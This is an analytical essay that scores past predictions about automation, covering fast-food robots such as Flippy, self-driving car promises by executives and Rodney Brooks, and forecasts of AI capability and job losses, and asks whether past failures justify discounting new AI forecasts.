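These figures rule out large-scale displacement so far, but they can't show what would happen if many restaurants installed the robots. Growing demand offset much of the labour that machines saved in the work of radiologists and secretaries, whereas robots have saved hardly any labour in fast food. Brian Justie of the UCLA Labor Center visited a restaurant that used Flippy in 2024 and saw "fewer people doing pretty much the same amount of work or more", with a limited menu. One visit is weak evidence, but it suggests that the robots could reduce staffing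 if restaurants found them worth buying.

### Why working machines did not spread

Restaurants lease Flippy for $5,000 to $6,000 a month, according to The Star's *Robots can make your fries, salads and guacamole*. Hull says $5,000 is less than the equivalent human would cost. At California's fast-food minimum wage of $20 an hour, $5,000 pays for 250 hours of work, or about eight hours a day. The robot has to replace a full shift every day before the saved wages cover the lease. At $12 an hour, it would have to replace nearly 14 hours a day. Payroll taxes lower these thresholds a little, and Miso also claims savings on oil and wasted food.

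Even this price may be too low to sustain. Miso's cost of goods sold was $1.43 million in 2025, or about $100,000 for each of the 14 robots in use at the end of the year. A year's lease brings in $60,000 to $72,000. The cost per robot is a rough estimate because the number of robots changed during the year. Creator's costs are harder to judge because Vardakostas would not tell Fast Casual what the burger machine cost to build or maintain.

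A robot that does one task also leaves the others to the staff. In Flippy's first two days, faster grilling helped little because people still assembled the burgers at the old speed. Rogelberg cites a 2024 study by researchers at MIT and IBM that gives the example of a bakery with five employees, each paid $48,000 a year. If AI took over a visual inspection task that makes up 6% of their work, the bakery would save about $14,000 a year, much less than the system would cost. The bakery would also struggle to realise that saving by cutting staff, because the task adds up to less than one full-time job.

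Automating one task saves too little, so the alternative is to automate the whole kitchen. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that restaurants will get the full benefit only if they redesign themselves around the robots. AMF and Creator both tried roughly this, and it was expensive. James Jordan, a former founder of Miso, told The Spoon that founders start with huge projects whose "capital curve" is too steep. Automating every task costs too much before the first sale.

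Menus make both approaches harder. Joseph Engelberger, a pioneer of industrial robots who had worked with McDonald's, said in 1987 that fast-food chains "desperately want to automate" but that nobody had built a robot that could do a variety of tasks economically. Many later machines still did only one kind of task. Chipotle tested Miso's tortilla-chip robot at one restaurant from 2021 to 2023, then ended the trial. Zume reportedly struggled to keep melted cheese on pizzas baking in a moving truck. Every extra machine also needs cleaning and repair, often in a kitchen with little room to work around it.

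Better AI should help robots handle varied menus, but it does less to lower the price of motors and steel. Ioana Marinescu and Konrad Kording found in 2025 that the cost of robots was falling more slowly than the cost of AI software. Hull disputes this for Flippy, saying its arm costs 80% less to produce than it did five years ago. If that is true, cost is a much smaller obstacle than it was, and the number of installations should start to rise soon.

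### Promises from people selling robots

Miso's CaliBurger forecast is the easiest to score. Miso gave itself two to three years, and at least nine have passed, so the delay ratio is at least three. The forecast is better described as wrong than as early, because CaliBurger has removed its robots. Most of the other predictions came from companies that were selling machines or raising money, so their failure is better evidence about sales promises than about independent forecasts. Even universities can blur this distinction. Moss describes a 2020 press release from Ball State University announcing that the question was "not whether robots will take over restaurants, but when", although the study behind it had asked focus groups of diners for their opinions.

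| Kind of claim | Claim | Who made it | Due date | State now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A machine makes 400 burgers an hour without help | Momentum Machines | 2012 (presented as already working) | 120 an hour claimed at the public opening in 2018 |
| Deployment | Burger robots in more than 50 CaliBurger restaurants | Miso Robotics | End of 2019 | Wrong: a handful installed, all removed by December 2024 |
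| Deployment | Flippy in nearly a third of about 350 White Castle restaurants | White Castle | None | 14 Flippys across all customers at the end of 2025 |
| Deployment | Bowl-making machines in "tens of locations" | Wonder | 2027 | Not yet due; one site announced in September 2026 |
| Displacement | A machine to "completely obviate" kitchen workers | Vardakostas | None | Limited-service restaurant jobs up 32% from 2012 to 2024 |

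## Predictions about self-driving cars

Self-driving cars drew more predictions with specific dates than burger robots did, and many came from the heads of large companies. Engineers had already been working on the problem for decades. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself, with people on board, along 20 kilometres of public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. According to Brooks, cars with nobody inside first appeared on public roads at the end of 2017, in Phoenix. They belonged to Waymo, an Alphabet company that grew out of Google's self-driving project.

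Most of the predictions did not come true on time, like earlier ones about secretaries and fast-food cooks. But self-driving cars then spread, and Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week. The case therefore tests the sceptics' predictions as well as the enthusiasts'.

### What executives promised

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience self-driving cars, which implies a deadline of 2017. Waymo opened rides with no driver in the car to the public in October 2020, in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler. The wait was about eight years instead of five, a delay ratio of 1.6. Brin's prediction did comparatively well partly because a few hundred riders in one suburb were enough to fulfill it.

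Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, told a TED audience in 2015 that his elder son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that the team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. In late 2019, when that time was up, the project, by then called Waymo, was offering driverless rides only to a restricted group of customers in Chandler, Arizona. Urmson was describing an ambition, so it is unclear how likely he thought the team was to achieve it.

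Carmakers made more specific predictions. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a large ride-hailing service by 2021. It closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors told investors in late 2017 that it expected to launch a robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, which gives a delay ratio of a little over two. GM suspended the service in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and disbanded Cruise in December 2024.

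Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Neither happened. Uber, Lyft's larger rival, had hoped self-driving cars would make it profitable, but it got rid of its self-driving division in December 2020. Brooks (2021) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that Uber handed over $400 million in cash along with the division.

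Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the boldest promise at an investor event on 22 April 2019. "We will have more than one million robotaxis on the road," he said, referring to 2020 (CBS News, *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*). He also expected to sell cars with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021 (Allan, 2019, *Elon Musk plans robotaxis from Tesla by 2020*). Tesla had no robotaxis at the end of 2020. The delay ratio for the prediction of one million robotaxis is already about 4.5 and still rising.

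Musk had a commercial interest in self-driving cars. Deccan Chronicle reported that Tesla had offered a feature called "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016 while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Musk also showed investors a slide of what owners might earn by renting out their cars as robotaxis. The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) quotes him as saying of some of the figures, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there."

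Elon Musk kept setting new dates for full autonomy. In July 2020 he predicted it for that year, and in December for 2021. Mathews (2025) reported in Fortune that in April 2025 Musk promised paid rides in fully autonomous cars in Austin that June, and a business in several cities by the second half of 2026. Tesla launched in Austin in 2025, but with an employee in the front passenger seat of every car.

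A list of these promises compiled before their deadlines is better evidence than one compiled afterward, which could single out the worst. Brooks saved such a list in March 2017, with 21 predictions by executives and companies. Twelve had passed their deadlines by January 2021 without coming true. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of the 20 predictions in another version of the list were due by the end of 2025, and that none of the 18 had come true, even late. The misses are related, so they are much weaker evidence than 18 independent misses would be. The count probably also depends on Brooks's strict definition of "driverless".

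### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own predictions for the next 32 years and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He used three labels: "BY" a year means the event will happen by then, "NET" ("no earlier than") a year means it won't happen before then, and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means it won't happen before 2050. Brooks wanted to temper what he saw as irrational exuberance, and many readers called him a pessimist.

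The most important driving predictions concern taxis and special lanes:

| Event in the United States | Brooks's date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | NET 2021 | No such lane exists | Right |
| A lane where such cars communicate and drive close together at high speed | NET 2024 | No such lane exists | Right |
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Cruise charged for night rides in San Francisco in 2022 | Right |
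| Services over larger areas in ten major cities | NET 2025 | Waymo reached 11 cities in April 2026 | Right |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in late 2026 | Not due, almost certainly right |
| A taxi between any two addresses in part of a major city | NET 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Wrong if remote help is acceptable |

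Brooks also expected neither driverless delivery fleets nor profitable self-parking garages before 2023, and his 2026 scorecard lists no counterexample to either prediction. He says he has not changed the dates, but the later scorecards list 2021 instead of 2022 for the first taxi service, a discrepancy that doesn't change the verdict.

This is a much better record than the executives', but the label "no earlier than" makes it look better than it is. Such a prediction is correct if the event happens on the date, 30 years later or never. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every entry would now be wrong about three of the taxi services, but would match Brooks on the freeway lanes, which nobody has built. A BY date tests whether a forecaster is too optimistic. The driving table has only one, for the prediction that a major city will ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031,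 which Brooks now says is "in grave danger". He also attached no probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can check his calibration.

The distance between the NET dates and the events is more informative. Brooks was very close on the first restricted service and within about a year on service in ten cities. He was about eight years too pessimistic about how soon one of these limited services would become a taxi that goes anywhere, unless its use of remote help disqualifies it.

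Brooks says he was surprised by how rapidly launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew. It had launched 46 times when he made his predictions, and 582 times by the start of 2026. He calculates that launches grew 38% a year for eight years, a very high rate for complex hardware. He had made no specific prediction about Falcon 9, so this doesn't count against his score. He also correctly expected the "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, but admits he had no idea it would be large language models.

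Other sceptics drew stronger conclusions when Cruise collapsed. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that sceptics may have felt "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. It also quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". But Waymo kept running, and 26 months after that column it was giving 500,000 rides a week. Cruise's failure was good evidence about the company itself, but people who concluded from it that the whole technology had failed overreacted.

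### Do cars with remote help count?

No Waymo employee sits in the car, but Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* describes three groups of people who still help it. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff can give the car instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, though they don't steer it. Gig workers go out to do jobs like closing a door a passenger left open. Brooks therefore rates the San Francisco service "hemming and hawing", a verdict he added in 2025 for things that look like what companies promised but rely on people behind the scenes.

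In calvinfo's forum thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one commenter accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and cited about 10,000 miles between "disengagements" for Waymo in 2024. Another replied that this figure leaves out remote advice, because a disengagement is a full return to manual control. The second commenter also said it was the companies that were rules lawyering.

Brooks set the rule before Waymo succeeded, writing in January 2019 that a driverless taxi must have no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". In 2021 he refused to count the Chandler service because it had remote overseers. He has not always applied the rule consistently. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, called the Cruise taxis he had taken "truly driverless", and he withdrew the description after Cruise admitted that people intervened a few per cent of the time. In July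 2026 he relaxed the rule for his 50-city prediction by counting services with remote operators. The change does not affect the result of that prediction, since nobody will reach 50 cities by the end of 2027. If he also relaxed the rule for the any-address taxi, he would have to mark that prediction wrong.

California now publishes figures that help show how much Waymo's remote staff do. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 at which the remote team helped a car, or about one every 200 miles and four for every 100 rides. Cruise reportedly needed help every five miles or so in 2023, and Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed help was usually needed every few miles. That belief was far off, unless Waymo's staff also give a great deal of advice to moving cars, which a count of stops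 could miss.

Whether a car that sometimes needs advice from remote staff counts as driverless depends on the claim. It doesn't meet a promise that cars will be capable of handling everything alone. The remote staff matter much less to claims about deployment and displacement, because the car still carries passengers without a taxi driver.

Brooks has a better defence of his predictions than remote help. He specified in advance, in his 2018 post, that the milestones were "about viable sustainable businesses" rather than demonstrations, and it is far from clear that Waymo meets that condition.

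### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo reported 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 in late March 2026. Pichai (2026) told investors in the *Q1 2026 earnings call* that the number had doubled in less than a year. Waymo had set a target of one million a week by the end of 2026. The target was ambitious but not absurd, since rides had just doubled in about eleven months and would now have to double in nine.

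Waymo will almost certainly miss its target. On 17 November 2026 a spokesperson still gave the weekly figure as "over half a million", and Alphabet had left it out of its two previous earnings calls. The forecasting site FutureSearch estimates from mileage and fleet size that the real number is between 550,000 and 700,000, and gives a 10% chance that the next reported figure will exceed 880,000.

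Waymo has added cities faster than Brooks expected. It served five at the end of 2025, and Brooks thought it had a good shot at ten by the end of 2026. It had 11 by April, 14 by early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and 15 by late October. But Waymo has fallen well short of its own forecast. In February it talked of adding more than 20 cities during the year, including London and Tokyo, and it has added about nine since then.

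The most detailed ride figures come from California. Hubbard counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier. September was a record month, but rides for the quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter while miles driven rose 18%. The cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars around to prepare new areas. If weak demand is the reason, adding cars will not get Waymo to a million rides a week.

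Profitability is the weakest part of Waymo's case. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and other businesses, took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, up from a $1.43 billion loss a year earlier. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's share, so the figures don't show what Waymo loses per ride. Investors are still paying for the expansion of Waymo, which raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. In 2023 Brooks called self-driving taxis "decades away from profitability" (Slashdot, *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*), and nothing has yet proved him wrong.

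### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Tesla's taxi service started in Austin with about 30 cars. In October 2025 Musk said there would be 500 by the end of the year, and in November he said the fleet would double, which would make about 60. Brooks wrote in July 2026 that all of Tesla's taxis still had a safety driver on board or a chase car behind. Brooks is openly hostile to Musk, and commenters in the forum thread had reported seeing Teslas driving in Austin with nobody inside. Even if those reports are right, a few empty cars fall far short of the business in several cities that Musk promised for the second half of 2026.

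Amazon's Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go has given more than 10 million robotaxi rides, while Waymo passed 20 million in early 2026. Apollo Go therefore belongs in any count of working robotaxis, but American arguments about whether the technology has "arrived" often omit it. Chinese announcements need the same checks as American ones. In late 2020 AutoX said it had removed both in-car and remote drivers, but only its own employees could try the service, and Brooks found no article that established whether anyone was monitoring the cars remotely.

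### Taxi and truck drivers

When Brooks made his predictions, he noticed that people feared truck-driving jobs were about to disappear, but they have not disappeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 1.9 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2016 and 2.2 million in 2024. It also counted about 204,000 taxi drivers in 2024 and projects 11% more by 2034. Like the bureau's projections for secretaries, this projection is a poor guide if the technology spreads unusually fast.

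By a rough calculation, Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would keep about 6,250 full-time drivers busy, assuming each driver completes two rides an hour for 40 hours a week. That is around 3% of the country's taxi drivers, and a smaller share if the many part-time Uber and Lyft drivers are included. Some of these rides would not have happened without Waymo, so it has taken over less work than this. The effect on drivers is too small to see in national figures, but those in San Francisco may well feel it because the rides are concentrated in a few cities.

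### Why it took so long

Ordinary driving was easier to automate than unusual situations. Brooks wrote in 2021 that a "long tail" of unusual situations, along with some fairly common ones, had delayed the self-driving revolution. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that unusual situations can still stop a large fleet. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm first. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so cars waited at junctions and blocked them. Because the cars in a fleet run the same software, they can make the same mistake all over a city and block far more streets than one confused human driver would.

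Roadworks have caused more persistent trouble. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and returned at the end of July. Waymo's fix did not prevent further incidents. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes three Waymos entering a closed work zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), and *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported recalls a few days later. The recall filings covered 4,488 vehicles.

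Nobody was hurt at the work zone. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the ban with Waymo's claim that its cars crash far less often than human drivers. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, counting even the lightest contact. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record. Waymo and supporters of the ban can both be right, because a low average rate doesn't rule out a rare mistake that could kill a road crew.

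Proving that self-driving cars are safe takes a great many miles, because human drivers seldom kill anyone. The American rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have an e^(−1.2N) chance of covering N hundred million miles without a death, which falls to 5% when N is about 2.5. A company would need around 250 million miles without a death before it could say with 95% confidence that its cars were less deadly than people. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts Waymo's driving at 50 million miles a quarter, enough to reach that total in 15 months. Waymo could not have proved this in late 2020, when by Brooks's account it was aiming for 100 driverless rides a week. Less serious crashes are more common and give evidence sooner, but a company still has to deploy a lot of cars before it can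 show that they are safe.

Self-driving services also need permission for each place they operate, whereas a phone app can be released in every city on the same day. California regulators approved a large expansion in August 2026, including Sacramento and San Diego. Before Waymo opens service in a city, it runs closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads, and then it admits riders gradually. It began admitting people from the waiting lists in San Diego and Tampa in early September and opened both cities to everyone on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

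Waymo also has to pay for vehicles, depots, charging and cleaning, while Uber's drivers supply their own cars. Anonymous commenters in the forum thread estimated that Waymo's Jaguars cost more than $150,000 each and put the next model at a reported $75,000. At $150,000 each, the 4,488 recalled vehicles would have cost about $670 million, a third of what Other Bets lost in one quarter, so the cars alone can't explain the losses.

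Brooks gives a more general explanation in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He argues that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people make bad predictions when they expect one to move at the speed of another. This fits the executives of 2016 well, since they had seen cars improve quickly in tests and expected fleets to grow at the same pace. It fits Waymo since 2020 less well, because going from a target of 100 driverless rides a week to 500,000 in a little over five years is fast, even though the total is still small next to all the journeys Americans make by car.

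### Failed, late or successful

The predictions were wrong when judged by the dates and quantities they gave. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis, Zimmer's forecast about car ownership, and all 18 executive promises failed, and driving jobs still exist.

A more modest prediction, that members of the public would be able to hail a car with no driver in it, came true late. It happened about three years after Brin's and GM's deadlines. The delay ratios, 1.6 for Brin and a little over two for GM, are much smaller than Musk's. Ford's and Lyft's predictions were worse than late, because both companies gave up and somebody else built the service.

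The technology can fairly be called a success in the places where Waymo operates. People in San Francisco can order and pay for a ride in a car without a driver, and people in California take about 50,000 such rides a day. A sceptic who concluded from the missed deadlines of 2020 and 2021 that this would not happen in the 2020s would have been wrong. It is still unclear whether Waymo will become profitable, and the service could work well but never cover its costs.

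| Kind of claim | Claim | Who made it | Due date | State now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Cars that drive anywhere, in any conditions, without help | Musk | End of 2020 | Wrong: no company claimed to have one in January 2026 |
| Deployment | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | Brin | 2017 | Late: public driverless rides began in October 2020 |
| Deployment | A robotaxi service in dense cities | General Motors | 2019 | Late: paid rides in 2022, closed by December 2024 |
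| Deployment | A large ride-hailing service using cars without steering wheels | Ford | 2021 | Wrong: Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Deployment | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | Musk | End of 2020 | Wrong: none at the time, a few dozen supervised cars in 2025 |
| Deployment | No taxi between any two addresses in a major city | Brooks | Before 2032 | Wrong if remote help is acceptable; open if the service must be profitable |
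| Deployment | One million paid rides a week | Waymo | End of 2026 | "Over half a million" in November 2026; almost certain to miss |
| Displacement | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | Zimmer | 2021 | Wrong |
| Displacement | Truck-driving jobs disappear | A common fear around 2018 | None | Jobs grew from about 1.9 million in 2016 to 2.2 million in 2024 |

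## Whether past failures justify discounting new AI forecasts

Secretaries, burger robots and self-driving cars all serve as examples in a general argument for doubting AI forecasts:

1. Past predictions about automation came due too early.
2. They failed for a common reason.
3. Today's AI forecasts belong to the same reference class, meaning the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable with the present one.
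4. People should therefore discount today's AI forecasts.

Past failures are a fairly strong reason to discount forecasts that AI will soon remove a large share of jobs, but a much weaker reason to discount forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because past forecasts of this kind have failed less consistently.

### The record of AI predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a timeline for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The predicted waits clustered, with 34 of the 95 falling between 16 and 25 years. Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and these had predicted similar waits to the rest. Armstrong and Sotala thought newer predictions might well contain the same errors. But the fifteen failures provide little more evidence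 than one failure would, because they all concern the same event.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they had sorted predictions by whether each relied on expert authority, rather than by whether the predictor was an expert. Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. In Armstrong's new figures, 54% of predictions by researchers working on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but they suggest that people trying to build a technology expect it sooner than others do.

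Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, investigated for a grant-maker, the Open Philanthropy Project, whether people had repeatedly overhyped AI. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of the early optimism. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. The 65 published forecasts he examined include only three of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992. The common joke that AI has always been twenty years away is therefore inaccurate.

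Some of the famous failures are also exaggerated. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Simon was wrong about capability, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article made at least one basic error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

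A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a fairer picture than the forecasts usually quoted as examples of hype. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022, so nearly six in ten were too early. The other 42% were not, but accounts of AI hype rarely mention them.

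### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

In the best-known recent estimate, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a classifier (a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples) on those labels and official descriptions of each occupation, and used it to rate the other occupations.

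*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 94% of the training occupations that the classifier rated as at risk were already labelled at risk. This shows that the classifier could reproduce Frey and Osborne's judgments, but not that the judgments were right. According to slides from the research project Technequality, the labels came from expert opinion rather than data, and the 47% is the share of jobs with at least a 70% probability of belonging to the automatable group. It does not mean that 47% of workers had a 70% chance of losing their jobs.

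In an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel compares the 47% figure with actual job losses. Losing 47% of jobs in 20 years would require a fall of about 27% per decade. From 1999 to 2018, occupations that shrank by at least 25% per decade accounted for only 9% of jobs, and total employment grew by 17%. Employment also grew between 2008 and 2018 in two of the supposedly vulnerable occupations in his article, by 30% for fast-food and counter workers and by 9% for heavy-truck drivers.

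These figures make the 47% look very unlikely as a forecast of job losses by 2033. But "at risk" is closer to a claim about capability, which employment figures cannot settle. Frey and Osborne named three barriers to automation: creativity, social intelligence, and complex perception or manipulation. Programs that write prose and make pictures have since overcome much of the creativity barrier, so Frey and Osborne may have underestimated the risk to some of the jobs they labelled "safe".

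The OECD later rated jobs by their individual tasks. Hyee reports that this put 14% of jobs at high risk across countries and 10% in the United States. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* finds that employment grew in all 21 countries it covers. Between 2012 and 2019, it grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. The ratings therefore seem to have identified which occupations would grow more slowly, and anyone who dismissed them because mass unemployment never came would have lost that information.

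### Failures that people remember

Lists of old automation predictions usually contain the ones that failed, because those are funnier. When a prediction comes true, people soon stop thinking of it as a prediction. This selection bias also affects the cases of secretaries, fast-food cooks and drivers, which are famous partly because the predictions about them did so badly.

Handel's list of occupations is less biased than a list of failed predictions because he took it from influential works on automation instead of choosing occupations by what happened to them. Of the 26 with figures for both 2008 and 2018, five shrank by at least a fifth: telemarketers (by 51%), computer programmers (41%), surgeons (30%), journalists (28%) and ticket agents (20%). A list of failed predictions would leave out all five. Handel thinks the fall in surgeons probably had other causes, and older software explains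 at least part of the decline in some of the others.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics missed some of these declines. It had projected that the number of telemarketers would fall by 11% and programmers by 3%, and that the number of ticket agents would grow by 8%. People who discount predictions of automation tend to forget that cautious forecasts can fail too.

Predictions of large job losses by a stated year have mostly been too early, but predictions of AI capabilities have erred in both directions, some too early and others too late.

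### Looking for a common cause

Hanson attributes the failures to people seeing an impressive demonstration and assuming that machines are about to do everything. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gives the example of the 1960s, when people reasoned that a machine that could play chess could surely do anything. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes a similar reaction to the Milwaukee-Matic, a machine tool. In 1963 Life showed one surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace, and quoted a union official who said that 60% of the members at one plant would be out of a job without a shorter working week. Only 180 of the machines were operating in the country. By the late 1960s unemployment had fallen to 3.5%, and public concern faded.

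A machine can also work well and still cost too much. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) gives the example of Unimate, an industrial robot that began operating at a General Motors factory in 1961. It picked up red-hot door handles, a task workers were glad to lose, but labour was plentiful and few manufacturers wanted to pay for an unproven machine. Cappelli (2026), who studies AI's effects on workplaces, says cost is also slowing the spread of today's systems.

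Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All* reprints Hanson's more general theory of why displacement stays slow while machines improve fast. Suppose the hardest job to automate needs a machine 10²⁰ times better than the easiest does, and jobs are spread evenly over those twenty powers of ten. If machines become ten times better every five years, they take over 5% of jobs in that time, a steady 1% a year despite exponential progress. In support, Hanson (2015), in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, notes that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement held fairly steady.

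The theory depends on jobs being spread evenly across levels of ability. If a third of all jobs needed about the same level, machines would seem to make little progress on them for years and then become able to do all of them at about the same time. Hanson says there is no particular reason to expect such a cluster, but steady displacement in the past cannot rule out a cluster at a level machines have not reached yet.

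The three forecasts also failed for largely different reasons. Growing demand and inflated estimates of savings made the clerical forecast wrong, cost held back the burger robots, and driving proved harder to automate than executives expected. All three forecasts assumed that deployment and job losses would follow quickly once a machine worked. That assumption is a good reason to doubt a forecast of displacement, but it provides little evidence about whether a forecast of capability is right.

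### Hanson's recurring booms

In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson said that concern about automation has boomed roughly every thirty years, in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, the 1990s, and again now. He asked whether there was any evidence that "now is different", as opposed to evidence that AI will make a big difference someday. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, was impressive, but so were the best demonstrations of earlier decades.

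The thirty-year rhythm is weak evidence because four booms give only three intervals and the dates are flexible. In his 2015 review, Hanson described being caught up in a wave of concern in the 1980s, not the 1990s. Handel puts the third wave in the late 1980s and describes it as a debate about wage inequality more than mass unemployment. The rhythm is also in public concern, which can recur at regular intervals whether or not the machines have changed.

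Hanson's forecasts of AI capability have held up badly. In 2015 he reported that experienced AI researchers typically saw 5 to 10% of the progress needed for human-level ability in 20 years of work on their subfields. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries. In 2019 he still thought it was at least a century away. Progress since then is very hard to reconcile with a rate of 5 to 10% every 20 years. His forecast about jobs has held up much better. In *This AI boom will also bust* (2016), he argued that even if self-driving vehicles displaced most drivers within a few decades, the rate of job loss would be within the historical range, and that ten more occupations of that size would have to disappear in the same period before the rate was clearly unusual.

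### Scholl and Hanson's test

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson (2019) tested whether an automation revolution had already begun, using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They reasoned that a revolution driven by a new kind of technology should change the amount of automation or the kinds of jobs it affects.

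"Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis" examined what predicted the level of automation in U.S. jobs from 1999 to 2019. Pay, employment and two published scores of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation between jobs. The 25 most useful features from O*NET, an official database of job descriptions, explained about 55%, and the vulnerability scores added little to them. The strongest predictor was how far equipment sets the pace of the work, which seems to fit assembly lines better than AI. The best predictors did not change over the period. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, lose pay or employment.

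This is good evidence that no general revolution in automation had reached American jobs by 2019. Hanson's *No Recent Automation Revolution* added in May 2025 that another five years of data did not change the results much. But Hanson's *Automation* cautions that the experts' standards may have drifted. If a job had to be more automated in 2019 than in 1999 to get the same rating, automation could have increased greatly without showing up in the data.

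The test also measures automation in use, so it cannot show how capable AI had become. A new capability might take years to affect the ratings. Scholl and Hanson's data do not support their suggestion that workers have little to fear even if a revolution does come, because they observed modest changes in automation, and much larger changes could have different effects.

### Choosing the reference class

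People can support almost any forecast with past cases if they are free to choose the cases. Armstrong and Sotala note that Kurzweil grouped AI with transistor counts and hard drive sizes, which had grown exponentially, and concluded that AI would too. They also mention Hanson's 2009 model, which uses the timing of past technological revolutions to suggest that another is due. Hanson has also used a different set of past cases to doubt such a revolution.

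A long record of failure can also end. Mother Jones (2013) cites the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that permanent progress in living standards was impossible. He was right about all of history until about 1798, when he published the argument, but the Industrial Revolution then proved him wrong. The example shows that such breaks happen but not how often, because people remember Malthus for the break. The Niskanen Center quotes the economist David Autor making the opposite point: "Of course this time is different; every time is different." So a difference matters only if it removes something that made earlier predictions fail.

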